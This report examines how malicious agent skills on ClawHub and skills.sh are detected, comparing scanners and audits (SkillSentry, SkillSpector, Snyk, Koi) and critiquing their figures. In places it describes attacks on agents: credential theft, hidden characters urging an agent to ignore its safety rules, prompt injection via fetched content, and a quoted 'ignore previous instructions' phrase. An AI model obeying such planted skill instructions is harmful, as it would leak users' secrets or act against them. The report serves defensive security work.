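2. It reads the skill's files for behaviour that might go beyond this, and plans a test for each case.
3. It sets up an ordinary environment and a second one with a decoy made for that test.
4. An agent does the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it.
5. The system reports the skill as unsafe only if a harmful action was completed, happened only with the skill, matches something in its files, and was not needed for the task.

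If the suspicious code never runs, the result is "unresolved".

For the currency skill, SkillSentry could read `rates.py` and create a decoy called `RATES_API_KEY`. Both the honest and the dishonest version would send the decoy, but the honest one would send it to the documented exchange-rate service, as the task requires.

The run without the skill matters because agents take many actions on their own. Pandey and colleagues ran such controls for a small part of their collection, and the agent used the shell and read environment variables in every one. Without the controls, they could have attributed this behaviour to the skills.

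On Guo and colleagues' benchmark, *MalSkillBench*, SkillSentry found 94.7% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the benign ones. On two other benchmarks, it found 96.1% and 99.5% of the harmful skills. Li and colleagues did not test it on a whole registry, where harmful skills are much rarer. If 0.16% of a registry's 98,380 skills were malicious, as in the January study, the *MalSkillBench* rates would produce roughly 150 correct detections and about 2,300 false alarms.

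In a test without the step that reads the files first, recall dropped to between 2% and 8%, because unguided tasks rarely triggered the harmful code. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 25 or 50 harmful skills per benchmark, so 4% probably means 1 skill out of 25, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The January study may have missed harmful code for the same reason, since GPT-5.2 wrote its test requests from each skill's name, description and entry points, without seeing the suspicious code.

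Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, found that a language model detects malicious skills much better when it has evidence from running them as well as their content. They tested their system on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The model scored 0.70 with only the skill's content, 0.85 with evidence from test runs added, and 0.89 with static analysis results added as well. Their sandbox agent skips dangerous steps and records why, so an instruction to steal a key can count as evidence even if the agent never follows it.

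SkillSentry doesn't measure intent, however. Li and colleagues describe a skill that is advertised as asking before it deletes temporary files but deletes them without asking. SkillSentry showed that the files disappeared only when the skill was active, and labelled the skill malicious. But an author who forgot to write the confirmation step could have produced the same result. Under the January study's definition, a reviewer would still have to decide whether the omission was deliberate.

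The method is also slow and uses many tokens. On one benchmark, it took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, while Locate-and-Judge sent 660 tokens per skill to DeepSeek, so it is better suited to a list of candidates than to a whole registry. At two minutes each, testing the January study's 4,130 unconfirmed candidates one at a time would take less than six days and could show how many of the "dormant triggers" do any harm.

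## Checking scanners against each other and against the source repository

Running a skill to test a scanner's verdict takes time. It is quicker to check whether other scanners agree or to look at the repository the skill came from. Holzbauer and colleagues did both with their March 2026 collection.

### Fail rates by scanner

ClawHub and skills.sh publish the results of the scanners they use. Holzbauer and colleagues collected these results and ran two more scanners on both sites, Cisco's and their own classifier based on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The table gives the share of skills that each scanner flagged.

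| Scanner | Whose results | ClawHub | skills.sh |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's scanner | ClawHub | 41.9% | |
| GPT-5.3 classifier | The researchers | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| VirusTotal | ClawHub | 36.2% | |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | The researchers | 16.7% | 14.0% |
| Agent Trust Hub | skills.sh | | 13.8% |
| Snyk | skills.sh | | 7.7% |
| Socket | skills.sh | | 3.8% |

The highest scanner's flag rate is 2.5 times the lowest on ClawHub and about seven times the lowest on skills.sh. Rates differ less between registries, since the two scanners that ran on both flagged ClawHub's skills only 1.2 and 1.4 times as often as those on skills.sh. The gap between OpenClaw's 41.9% and Socket's 3.8% is therefore probably due mostly to differences between the scanners.

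The 46.8% from the start of this report is the share of ClawHub skills that at least one of the site's scanners, VirusTotal and OpenClaw's, flags as suspicious, so it is higher than either scanner's own rate. "Suspicious" is a much weaker label than "malicious". In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) examined the labels behind ClawHub's flags in June. The site's language-model scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal had labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

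Even one scanner's flag rate on one site can change quickly. On May 31, VirusTotal's rate on ClawHub was only 8.0%, according to data from Koc and colleagues. They had results for over five times as many skills as Holzbauer and colleagues had, but the number of flags had risen only from 4,421 to 5,225. Either the newer skills were much cleaner than the earlier ones or VirusTotal had changed many of its verdicts.

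### Five scanners on the same skills

All five scanners in the skills.sh column checked the same 27,111 skills:

| Number of scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 72% were flagged by only one. The percentage of overlap between two scanners depends on which scanner's list is the denominator. For example, the GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10.2% of the skills that the classifier flagged. Both percentages count the same shared skills, and they differ because the classifier flagged about three times as many skills in total.

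The agreement is low but better than chance, so the scanners do react to a few of the same things. The counts add up to 11,747 flags, which means the average scanner flagged 8.7% of the skills. If five scanners flagged that many skills at random, the expected number flagged by all five would be 0.13, but these scanners agreed on 33. Random flags would also have been spread over at least 9,900 skills instead of 8,402.

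Low agreement can mean that the scanners look for different things, that they raise many false alarms, or both. If one scanner looks only for known malware and another only for instructions that hide something from the user, both could be right every time and never flag the same skill. Two scanners that flagged skills at random would also rarely agree. If all five scanners were looking for the same property, at least one would be wrong about each of the 8,369 skills on which they split, but the counts don't show which. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because it would discard every correct finding from a scanner that is the only one looking for some kind of attack.

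### What SkillSpector and VirusTotal inspect

By May, ClawHub was also using SkillSpector. According to NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the scanner first applies static rules for 64 patterns (NVIDIA's newer *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives the count as 68). Some rules match text, some trace whether a secret reaches the network, and some look up a skill's dependencies in a database of known vulnerabilities. An optional language model then reads the findings in context and discards false alarms.

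SkillSpector's list includes all 14 patterns from Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose study NVIDIA cites as the research behind the tool, so its agreement with SkillScan about a skill is weak confirmation. NVIDIA also puts SkillSpector's precision with the language model at about 87% but doesn't describe a test behind that figure, which may be SkillScan's 86.7%, rounded.

A critical finding adds 50 points to a skill's risk score, a high one 25, a medium one 10 and a low one 5. Skills with scripts get 1.3 times the points, and a score above 50 means "DO NOT INSTALL". The currency skill reads a key and sends it over the network. If the static rules treat that as a credential reaching the network, a critical finding, the skill scores at least 65. The language model might clear it, but only if the user has switched that stage on.

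Another pattern, of medium severity, covers skills that have no `permissions` field but whose code has detectable capabilities. The specification doesn't include this field, so an honest author who follows the specification could trigger the rule with almost any script.

Koc and colleagues compared SkillSpector with VirusTotal and with ClawHub's static rules. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the 67,453 skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static rules 6.6%. Of the 35,600 skills with any flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 468 by all three.

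They also report a kappa of at most 0.082 for any pair of scanners. That is very low, but kappa can't be high when one scanner flags six times as many skills as the other. SkillSpector and VirusTotal had a kappa of 0.045, and it would have been only about 0.16 even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged. SkillSpector flagged 63% of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so a VirusTotal flag makes a SkillSpector flag only slightly more likely.

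Which scanner flagged more skills varied with ClawHub's final verdict. Of the 206 skills judged "malicious", VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Of the 25,504 judged "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. Koc and colleagues attribute this to what the tools inspect. VirusTotal passes the bundled files to about 70 antivirus engines, which detect known malware. SkillSpector mainly assesses a skill's instructions and the access it requests.

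That explanation is plausible, but the verdicts can't show that either scanner is right. A language model produced them with the scanners' results in its input, so it may have labeled some skills malicious because VirusTotal had flagged them.

### Tests against human labels

To find out which scanner is right, somebody has to judge the skills independently. Xiong and Zhang did this for ClawHub, where three scanners (the site's language model, its static rules and VirusTotal) disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. The human check required the exact files behind each result, which left 276 skills, and they sampled 180 of these. Two annotators with experience in software security read the sampled skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The annotators judged whether each skill raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a much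 broader question than whether it is malicious.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67.4% | 61.1% | 81.3% |
| Static rules | 74.8% | 21.7% | 95.4% |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% | 25.1% | 84.5% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a review. Picking skills at random would be right about 39% of the time, and VirusTotal wasn't much better at 50.7%. This is a harsh test for a malware detector, since most of these concerns probably had nothing to do with malware.

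Using all three scanners together helped only a little. The published figures imply that at least one scanner flagged about 65% of the skills that deserved a review, compared with 61% for the language model alone. But precision, the share of flagged skills that deserved a review, fell from 67% to about 57%. Of the skills that no scanner flagged, 24% still deserved a review.

The 276 skills are not a random sample of ClawHub, because each had to match an archive from March exactly. The margins of error are also wide, and the language model's precision could be anywhere from 56% to 78%. Still, these results are better evidence about ClawHub's flags than any count of how often scanners agree.

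Combining detectors works better if a later step checks their findings. The scanner in *Scan Before You Install* then compares each finding with the evidence in the skill's files. In the researchers' own test, this check cut the share of harmless skills flagged from 33.5% to 4.6%, with recall still at 96%.

Other tests use skills whose labels are known in advance, and their results depend heavily on which skills are chosen. *AgentTrap* (2026) has 91 malicious skills and 50 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged none of the 91, although it had flagged most of the skills that ClawHub labeled malicious. This isn't very surprising, because the 91 are test cases that antivirus engines would have had no record of. SkillScan, with its language model, flagged 50 of the 91 (55%), well below the 82.5% recall that Liu, Wang and colleagues measured for vulnerabilities in general.

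Three tests of Cisco's scanner without a language model gave very different results:

| Test | Malicious skills flagged | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| *AgentTrap* | 29% (26 of 91) | 10% (5 of 50) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% (73 of 80) | 55% (33 of 60) |

The lowest figures come from *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which gave the scanners only each skill's main instruction text, so they couldn't find malicious code in separate scripts. It also counted only findings of high or critical severity. The mix of attacks and the choice of benign skills also differ between the tests. Truong-Le and colleagues tried Cisco's scanner with a language model as well, and it did worse, finding 68 of the 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagging 40 of the 60 benign ones. They used a small model, so this result is weak evidence of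 how a stronger one would do.

SkillSpector's results vary just as much. With its language model off and its own threshold for blocking a skill, it flagged none of the 839 malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' test. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a small, self-reported check at the company Workloft. They also left the language model off, but they scanned whole folders and counted any finding of high or critical severity, which gave 276 findings in 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. They read every finding and judged that 7 were accurate, though not malicious, and 269 were false alarms, such as one triggered by a skill that quotes "ignore previous instructions" to warn the agent about it.

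They also planted 10 malicious skills. This stricter rule blocked 9 of them, while SkillSpector's default threshold would have let 4 through. They wrote the planted skills themselves, and 30 of the skills they scanned were their own, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. But the check illustrates how much a flag rate can depend on the threshold.

### Counting repositories instead of skills

Flag rates also rise when researchers count repositories instead of individual skills. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues counted a skill as malicious if at least one scanner flagged it, which gave 12,004 of 62,219 skills (19.3%). (This must cover only the site's own three scanners, because the GPT-5.3 classifier alone flagged more than 12,004.) They counted a repository as malicious if it contained at least one flagged skill, which gave 3,878 of 8,451 repositories (45.9%).

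Nothing about the skills changed between the two counts. A repository on skills.sh holds about seven skills on average, and every extra skill is another chance of a flag. If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills at random, a repository with 10 harmless skills has a 40% chance of being called malicious:

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Repositories with more than 1,000 installs were the most likely to be counted as malicious, at 61.4%, even though skills with that many installs were flagged slightly less often than average, at 16.2%. Holzbauer and colleagues warn that this way of counting may overstate how common malicious repositories are.

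If a scanner rejects a skill for failing any one of several checks, its failure rate is not an estimate of how many skills are dangerous. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit whose first phase blocks a skill as soon as it fails one check. More than 90% of the popular ClawHub skills examined failed the full audit. Blocking a skill for one failed check makes sense if missing an attack is far worse than rejecting a good skill.

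### Does the skill fit its repository?

Suppose the currency skill is in a travel-budget app's repository. The app's documentation describes converting prices, and its other files use the same exchange-rate service. A scanner that checks only the skill's folder detects a key being sent off the machine, but someone who looks at the whole repository can see a reason for it.

Holzbauer and colleagues automated this second look. They started with 8,153 pairs of a skill and its repository in which both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged the skill. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887. Each pair got two scores:

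- **The codebase score** came from a language model, which read up to 200 lines of SKILL.md and the README (the repository's introductory page) and up to 100 lines from each of three other files. It judged whether the skill and the repository were about the same subject, whether their code was similar, whether the documentation fitted, and whether the repository itself looked malicious.
- **The metadata score** came from the repository's size, age, recent activity, stars, copies and reported issues.

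The combined score gives 70% of the weight to the codebase and 30% to metadata. Only 121 skills (4.2%) scored below 40, the range Holzbauer and colleagues interpret as a weak connection to the repository.

The 0.52% is a separate count of 15 cases in which the skill matched the code but the repository looked suspicious and was not a security tool. It leaves out skills that don't belong in an otherwise harmless repository, and one might expect to find an inserted attack among those.

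The 4.2% is also lower than it should be, because any repository that the model considered non-malicious automatically got a codebase score of at least 40. With an average metadata score of 42.9, a skill that had nothing in common with such a repository would still reach

$$0.7 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 42.9 \approx 40.9$$

and escape the lowest group. The model found at least a moderate match in subject for only 72% of the skills. The claim that the other 96% fit their repositories is therefore too generous.

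The metadata score may not help much either. When the researchers scored 1,500 randomly chosen repositories, the scores were similar to those of repositories with flagged skills. This could mean most flagged skills are harmless, or that age and stars don't distinguish harmless repositories from malicious ones.

The 0.52% is a share of sampled skills that two scanners had both flagged, not of all skills. Applying it to all 8,153 pairs would give about 42. The sample excluded skills that only one of the two scanners had flagged, and the comparison on skills.sh suggests that these make up the majority of flagged skills.

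Holzbauer and colleagues left out ClawHub because its skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with. The 46.8% and the 0.52% therefore describe different skills on different sites, and the check does not show that the first figure would fall to the second. For ClawHub, the best available figures come from Xiong and Zhang, whose annotators thought that more than half of the flagged skills in their pool deserved a review.

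Kassis and colleagues, who maintain the library of research skills mentioned earlier, say the repository check "removes the great majority of suspicions". It does, but a check that wrongly cleared malicious repositories would also remove suspicions, and there is little evidence that this one clears the right repositories. Of 20 sampled repositories with flagged skills, two had disappeared, and two reviewers judged the remaining 18 benign. With so few cases, the true share of suspicious repositories could still be as high as about 15%. And because the reviewers found no malicious repository, their review can't show whether the check would have recognised one.

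The same skill can also get different scores in different repositories. Among 354 skills that appeared in more than one, a skill's highest and lowest codebase scores typically differed by 15 points, and for a tenth of the skills they differed by about 34 or more. The skill is equally dangerous in each repository, so a good part of the score must come from the repository around it.

A malicious author can make the surrounding repository match the skill. A language model can write a matching README and a few other files in minutes, and the check reads only the beginning of a few files. An attacker who takes over an abandoned repository doesn't have to write these files. But many attackers may not bother, as the 85 skills made from one template suggest, and the check may catch them.

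Holzbauer and colleagues intend the score to help people decide which flagged skills to examine first, not to determine whether a skill is safe. Scoring the 3,000 sampled pairs cost about $24, which is cheap enough for that purpose. A reviewer could start with the 15 suspicious repositories and the 121 skills that fitted worst.

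## Reading the published audits of ClawHub and skills.sh

Many of the most widely quoted figures about agent skills come from security companies' blog posts. Snyk's audit, ToxicSkills, is worth reading closely because the company published three differing accounts of the same results. Snyk announced the results in a blog post on February 5, 2026. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) gave the details in a technical report with the same date, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, and later reworked the report into a research page.

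### What Snyk scanned

Snyk scanned a dump of every skill ClawHub had hosted up to February 3, along with the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) counted 40,285 skills on skills.sh two days later, so Snyk scanned roughly the most-used 0.25% of that registry.

The blog post says in one place that its 3,984 skills came from both sites, and in another that they came from ClawHub alone. ClawHub alone is almost certainly right. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that Snyk flagged 283 skills for exposing credentials. That is 7.1% of 3,984, which matches Snyk's rate for ClawHub. If 100 of the skills had come from skills.sh, 283 would be 7.3% of the remaining 3,884.

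The scanner, mcp-scan, combines fixed rules with several language models that act as judges. Snyk counted each skill once, however many versions it had, but counted a copy under another name or author as a new skill. These are the rates from the technical report:

| Finding | Level | ClawHub | skills.sh top 100 | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Critical | 2.6% | 0% | 91% |
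| Malicious code | Critical | 5.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 10.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Improper credential handling | High | 7.1% | 5% | 63% |
| Hardcoded secrets | High | 0.7% | 0% | 32% |
| Third-party content exposure | Medium | 17.7% | 9% | 54% |
| Unverifiable dependencies | Medium | 2.9% | 2% | 21% |
| Direct money access | Medium | 8.7% | 2% | 10% |
| Modifying system services | Medium | 7.6% | 3% | 39.5% |

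Of the ClawHub skills, 534 (13.4%) had a critical finding and 1,467 (36.8%) had a finding of any level. The researchers read flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 (1.9%) as malicious, but they acknowledge that they did not have time to read them all, so 76 is a minimum. The other 458 skills with critical findings are an unknown mix of false alarms and unconfirmed malicious skills.

### The headline and the table

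The blog post's title begins "Snyk Finds Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads". The 1,467 are skills with any kind of flaw, and the 36% is the same group expressed as a percentage. The rate for prompt injection in the table is 2.6%, or about 104 skills.

The title's claim doesn't hold even under a broader definition of prompt injection. Some skills (17.7%) read outside content in which a stranger could plant instructions, and some (2.9%) load code or instructions from outside while they run. Adding both groups to the 2.6% gives at most 23.2%, assuming no skill belongs to more than one group.

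Of the 1,467 skills, 933 had no critical finding. The most common finding was third-party content exposure, in about 705 skills. In a later audit on skills.sh (2026), Snyk reported this finding for a skill that looks up suspicious files in VirusTotal and another public threat database. The finding is accurate, because somebody could plant text in those databases to influence the agent, but the skill's purpose is to look things up there. The currency skill could get the same finding for fetching an exchange rate.

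The meaning of the 36.8% figure is also uncertain. The technical report first describes it as the share of skills with an issue of any severity, then as the share with an issue of "another severity level" than critical. If the second description were right, skills with only critical findings would have to be added, and the share with any issue could be as high as 50.2%. The first description is more likely and matches the blog post.

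The post also says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true if people picked at random from every skill ClawHub had ever hosted. Most people probably choose more popular skills, and none of the top 100 on skills.sh had a critical finding. But popularity is only a limited safeguard, because Snyk also saw malicious skills with high download counts, which attackers can inflate.

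### Are hardcoded secrets in 10.9% of skills or 0.7%?

A hardcoded secret is a password or key that an author has written into the skill itself. According to the blog post, 10.9% of ClawHub's skills contain one, which would be about 434 skills. In the technical report and on the later research page, the rate is 0.7%, and the text of both mentions 34 skills. (34 of 3,984 is 0.9%, not 0.7%, but the difference is only about six skills.) The lower figure is the one to use.

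Snyk probably made a copying mistake in the blog post. The rate for suspicious downloads, two rows higher in the table, is also 10.9%, and the post's version of the table leaves out the row for modifying system services. A mistake in one cell doesn't explain every difference between the post and the technical report, because the post also reports secrets in 2% of the top 100 skills, where the technical report has none.

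All three documents give the same total of 1,467 flagged skills. If Snyk had calculated that total with the wrong secrets figure, correcting it would remove up to about 400 skills that had no other finding, and the share of skills flagged could fall from 36.8% to about 26.8%. But the technical report gives the lower secrets figure and the same total, so the mistake most likely affected only the blog post's account of secrets.

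### How Snyk measured its accuracy

The blog post claims that the critical-level scanners have a 0% false-positive rate on legitimate skills and 90% to 100% recall on malicious ones.

The 0% means that none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh had a critical finding. Even if these had been a random sample of harmless skills, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, about 120 of the 534 ClawHub skills with critical findings would be false alarms.

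The top 100 skills weren't a random sample. Snyk's examples of suspicious downloads include programs from GitHub users it doesn't recognise. A hobbyist who shares a small program that way could easily trigger this finding, while the publisher of a top-100 skill is much less likely to. Snyk also reports that it tuned its scanners to avoid false positives on widely used legitimate skills. If the top 100 were among those skills, the test shows little about how the scanners perform on others.

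The recall figure is circular because Snyk found the 76 malicious skills by reading skills that its scanners had flagged. The 76 therefore exclude any malicious skill that all of the scanners missed.

Snyk also uses the 91% for prompt injection in two incompatible ways. It reports 91% as the scanner's recall, which would mean that all 76 malicious skills contained prompt injection and the scanner missed it in 7 of them. But it also reports that 91% of the malicious skills use prompt injection, which would mean that the other 7 contained none and the scanner missed no cases.

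The 100% for malicious code looks odd too. One of the 76 skills, moltbookagent, hides invisible characters in the agent's messages and tries to persuade the agent to ignore its safety rules. The researchers write in the technical report that it takes "no malicious action per se", yet a 100% rate means the scanner for malicious code must have flagged it. Either the skill does something else that they don't describe, or the scanner also flags malicious prose.

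The technical report warns that the accuracy figures hold only for a hand-picked test set. The blog post leaves out this warning and calls the numbers "real risk, not scanner noise". The later research page by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues omits both accuracy figures.

### Different counts on the same registry

Another security company, Koi, scanned ClawHub at about the same time and found far more malicious skills. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), 341 of the site's 2,857 skills were malicious, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every one. (The post's narrator is Yomtov's OpenClaw agent, Alex.)

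Koi attributes 335 of the 341 to a single campaign. These skills posed as wallet trackers, video downloaders and other popular tools, and their instructions included a "prerequisite" to install first. On Windows, this was a password-protected archive containing a program that records keystrokes, and on a Mac it was a disguised command. Koi decoded the command, followed it through two more downloads and found what appears to be Atomic Stealer, a commercially sold program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

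This is strong evidence, and it also explains how one person could validate so many skills. Once somebody has traced the template to real malware, checking another copy takes very little time. But Koi doesn't explain how it first picked out the suspicious skills, so it's hard to estimate how many it missed.

*ClawdPwned*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports 49 "likely malicious" skills among 2,556 on ClawHub. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection*, published on February 2, 2026, reports hundreds of malicious skills among the just over 3,000 it had analysed by then. Those analysed include 314 from a single ClawHub account, hightower6eu, all of which VirusTotal describes as malicious, based on a language model that reads the whole skill. No antivirus engine had flagged the example it discusses in detail.

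| Audit | Skills scanned | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | About 3,000 | At least 314 | About 10% or more |
| Snyk | 3,984 | At least 76 | At least 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 ("likely") | 1.9% |

Koi's rate is 6.3 times Snyk's, mostly because Koi confirmed 4.5 times as many skills (341 versus 76). Snyk's collection was also 1.4 times as large, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

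The gap is probably mainly due to Snyk not finishing its review. Its dump covered everything ClawHub hosted up to February 3, so it should have included most of hightower6eu's 314 skills. Yet Snyk confirmed only 76 skills in total, so it can't have confirmed most of the 314. Its scanners had probably flagged them, because these skills told users to download and run programs from untrusted sources, and about 434 skills in the dump had a finding for suspicious downloads. If Snyk's researchers had read every skill with a critical finding, their rate might well have been close to Koi's. The 341 skills that Koi found would be 8.6% of Snyk's collection.

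*ClawdPwned* is harder to reconcile with Koi's count. Timing could explain much of the difference, because without the campaign's 335 skills, Koi would have found only 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A crawl shortly before the attackers uploaded most of their skills, or shortly after ClawHub removed them, would give a much lower rate. According to the abstract, OpenClaw had over 141,000 stars on GitHub, while Ling and colleagues put it above 170,000 by early February. The researchers therefore probably wrote the abstract within a few days of Koi's audit, but that estimate is too rough to show whether they collected the skills before or after the main wave of uploads.

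Their criteria also differ. *ClawdPwned* judges skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common security risks in applications that use language models. The list covers weaknesses regardless of intent. One of the 49 is cgallic/wake-up-skill, which *ClawdPwned* counts as likely malicious because it plants outside content in the agent's memory. VirusTotal examined wake-up, a skill by the same author and probably the same one, which tells agents to recruit other agents. VirusTotal considered the technique dangerous but thought the skill looked like an art project or social experiment.

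Two audits can count the same skill for different reasons. *ClawdPwned* includes reddit-trends because the skill helps people manipulate votes with several accounts. OpenSourceMalware's *Clawdbot skills ganked your crypto*, which documented the first wave of attacks, lists the same skill as part of a malware campaign that began on January 27.

The breakdown in *ClawdPwned* also doesn't fit its total of 49 malicious skills. According to the abstract, 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, 90.5% gave the agent too much freedom to act and 69.6% had supply-chain problems. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of skills out of 49. The smallest group that fits all three has 158 members, so the researchers may have calculated the percentages from a larger set of suspicious skills, or from individual findings. The total of 49 could still be right, but it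 is unclear what the percentages describe.

The matching 1.9% figures from Snyk and *ClawdPwned* are therefore probably a coincidence. Snyk's comes from an unfinished count of confirmed malware, while the one in *ClawdPwned* covers likely malicious skills under a broader definition.

Some other estimates differ more. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's finding that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks carried malicious payloads. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that the security company ESET classified just over 3,000 of roughly 900,000 skills, or about 0.3%, as malicious and another 25,000 as suspicious. ESET's collection was far larger than ClawHub in early February, when one campaign made up more than a tenth of the site.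 By February 16, ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had raised its count of malicious skills to 824, or at most 7.7% of the total.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills, about 12 times as many as in February. Submissions are useful for studying how attackers hide instructions, but they are not a random sample of a registry. People may be more likely to submit skills they distrust, while an automated system might submit every skill it handles.

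### What "critical" means on skills.sh

Ling and colleagues classified about 9% of the 40,285 skills on skills.sh as a "critical risk". Snyk found no critical issues in the top 100 skills on the same registry. Popular skills may well be safer than the rest, but "critical" also means different things in the two studies.

Ling and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the name, description and SKILL.md of each skill. They asked it to assign one of four risk levels based on the worst the skill could do:

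| Level | Meaning | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Safe | 54% |
| L1 | Privacy risk | 5% |
| L2 | Moderate risk, such as changing or sending something | 30% |
| L3 | Critical risk, such as running arbitrary commands | 9% |

A skill can therefore reach the top level because of what it can do, even if it is well made and its author is honest. Software engineering skills had the highest share at L3 (14%), while 75% of content creation skills were at L0. Snyk, by contrast, uses "critical" for signs of an actual attack.

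The 9% is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of skills that could do serious damage if an attacker took control of the agent or the agent made a bad mistake. It could be too low, because the model didn't read the skills' scripts. It also depends on the judgement of one fairly small model. It can't be compared with Koi's 11.9%, although the two numbers look similar.

Readers can look up a single skill's audits on skills.sh, but they need to read them with the same care. The skills.sh page for *virustotal-automation* (2026) shows that Gen's Agent Trust Hub failed that skill on February 16, while the security company Socket passed it the same day. One reason listed for the failure was that the agent fetches plans from a remote server and follows them, so anyone who took over the server could direct the agent. As with the scanners compared earlier, the two auditors may have been looking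 for different things.

### Companies that sell scanners

Most of these audits come from companies that sell protection against the problem they describe. Snyk's blog post has a long section on the company's products and ends by inviting readers to "let Snyk help you choose safely". Snyk's *Evo Agent Scan*, a product page, repeats the incorrect claim about prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. It also counts exposed secrets as critical issues, although Snyk's own scheme ranks them one level lower. Koi ends its post by offering to show how its product would have caught the campaign.

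The mistakes in Snyk's headline and secrets figure all make the problem look bigger, and a large number is good advertising. They may still be honest mistakes. The figures that correct them come from Snyk's own researchers, and Snyk probably wouldn't have printed the 2.6% in the same blog post if it wanted to hide it.

The companies have also done useful work that academic studies were too slow to do. OpenSourceMalware dates the first malicious upload in its timeline to January 27. By February 5, Snyk and VirusTotal had both published detailed accounts of such attacks. People who install skills every day need that information within days, even if the rates later need correcting.

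They also publish data that other people can use. Koi's post lists all 341 skills by name, along with the addresses of the attackers' servers and hashes of the malware, so a company can block them and a researcher can check the findings. The real attacks in the benchmark by Guo and colleagues came from public reports of this kind. Snyk's scanner is free to use, and Koi offers a free skill that checks others against its database. (Users should make sure they have the real one, since Koi later found malicious skills posing as security scanners.)

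Reports from companies can also help get malicious skills removed. Koi gave ClawHub its full list. When Snyk published its results, 68 of the 76 skills it had confirmed as malicious were no longer available on ClawHub, though it isn't clear whose reports led to their removal. The other 8 could still be installed, and Snyk published their names and addresses.

### A checklist for reading an audit

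- **Look up the headline figure in the results table.** Check that the table uses the same description for it.
- **Find the number of skills scanned, the registry and the date.** Pogorelec (2026), in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, reports on a count by the security company Acronis. A count like this can't be turned into a rate without the number of skills checked.
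- **Check what the label means.** "Critical" can describe an attack, a careless mistake or simply a powerful tool.
- **Find out how many flagged skills a person read.** If the review was incomplete, the confirmed count is a minimum.
- **Check who chose the skills for the accuracy test.** Recall needs malicious skills that the scanner didn't find itself, and the false-positive rate needs ordinary harmless skills as well as popular ones.
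- **See how many of the malicious skills share a publisher or template.** One campaign can account for nearly the whole rate.
- **Look for a list of the skills, ideally with version numbers.** Without one, nobody else can check the verdicts.

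## Scanning again after skills change or disappear

A scan covers the skills that a registry listed on the day of the crawl, and that list soon goes out of date. Liu, Chen and colleagues found 98,380 skills in their January 2026 crawl. When they refreshed it later in the year, they found about 1.24 million, 12.6 times as many. Even if all the January skills were still listed and unedited, the original scan would cover only 8% of the larger collection.

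Individual registries grew quickly too. skills.sh had 40,285 skills on February 5 and, according to Holzbauer and colleagues, 86,800 on March 9. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues later reported more than a million. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills in Koi's first audit to 18,412 on March 9 and at least 67,453 by the end of May. These counts include copies.

The share of malicious skills can change just as fast. Koi found another 483 malicious skills on ClawHub between its first audit and February 16, while the registry grew by more than 7,800 skills. So at most about 6% of the newer skills were malicious, about half the 11.9% in the first audit.

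The number of malicious skills found can rise even as their share of all skills checked falls. In *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, Palmer (2026) reports that ESET's count of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the first half of 2026. If the number of skills ESET checked grew by a larger factor over the same months, the malicious share fell.

### How often authors revise their skills

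*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sampled 7,959 SKILL.md files from GitHub and found that their developers had revised at least 40%. In 55% of the revised skills, a rule or procedure had changed, so a scan of the first version would have covered different instructions from the ones agents now follow.

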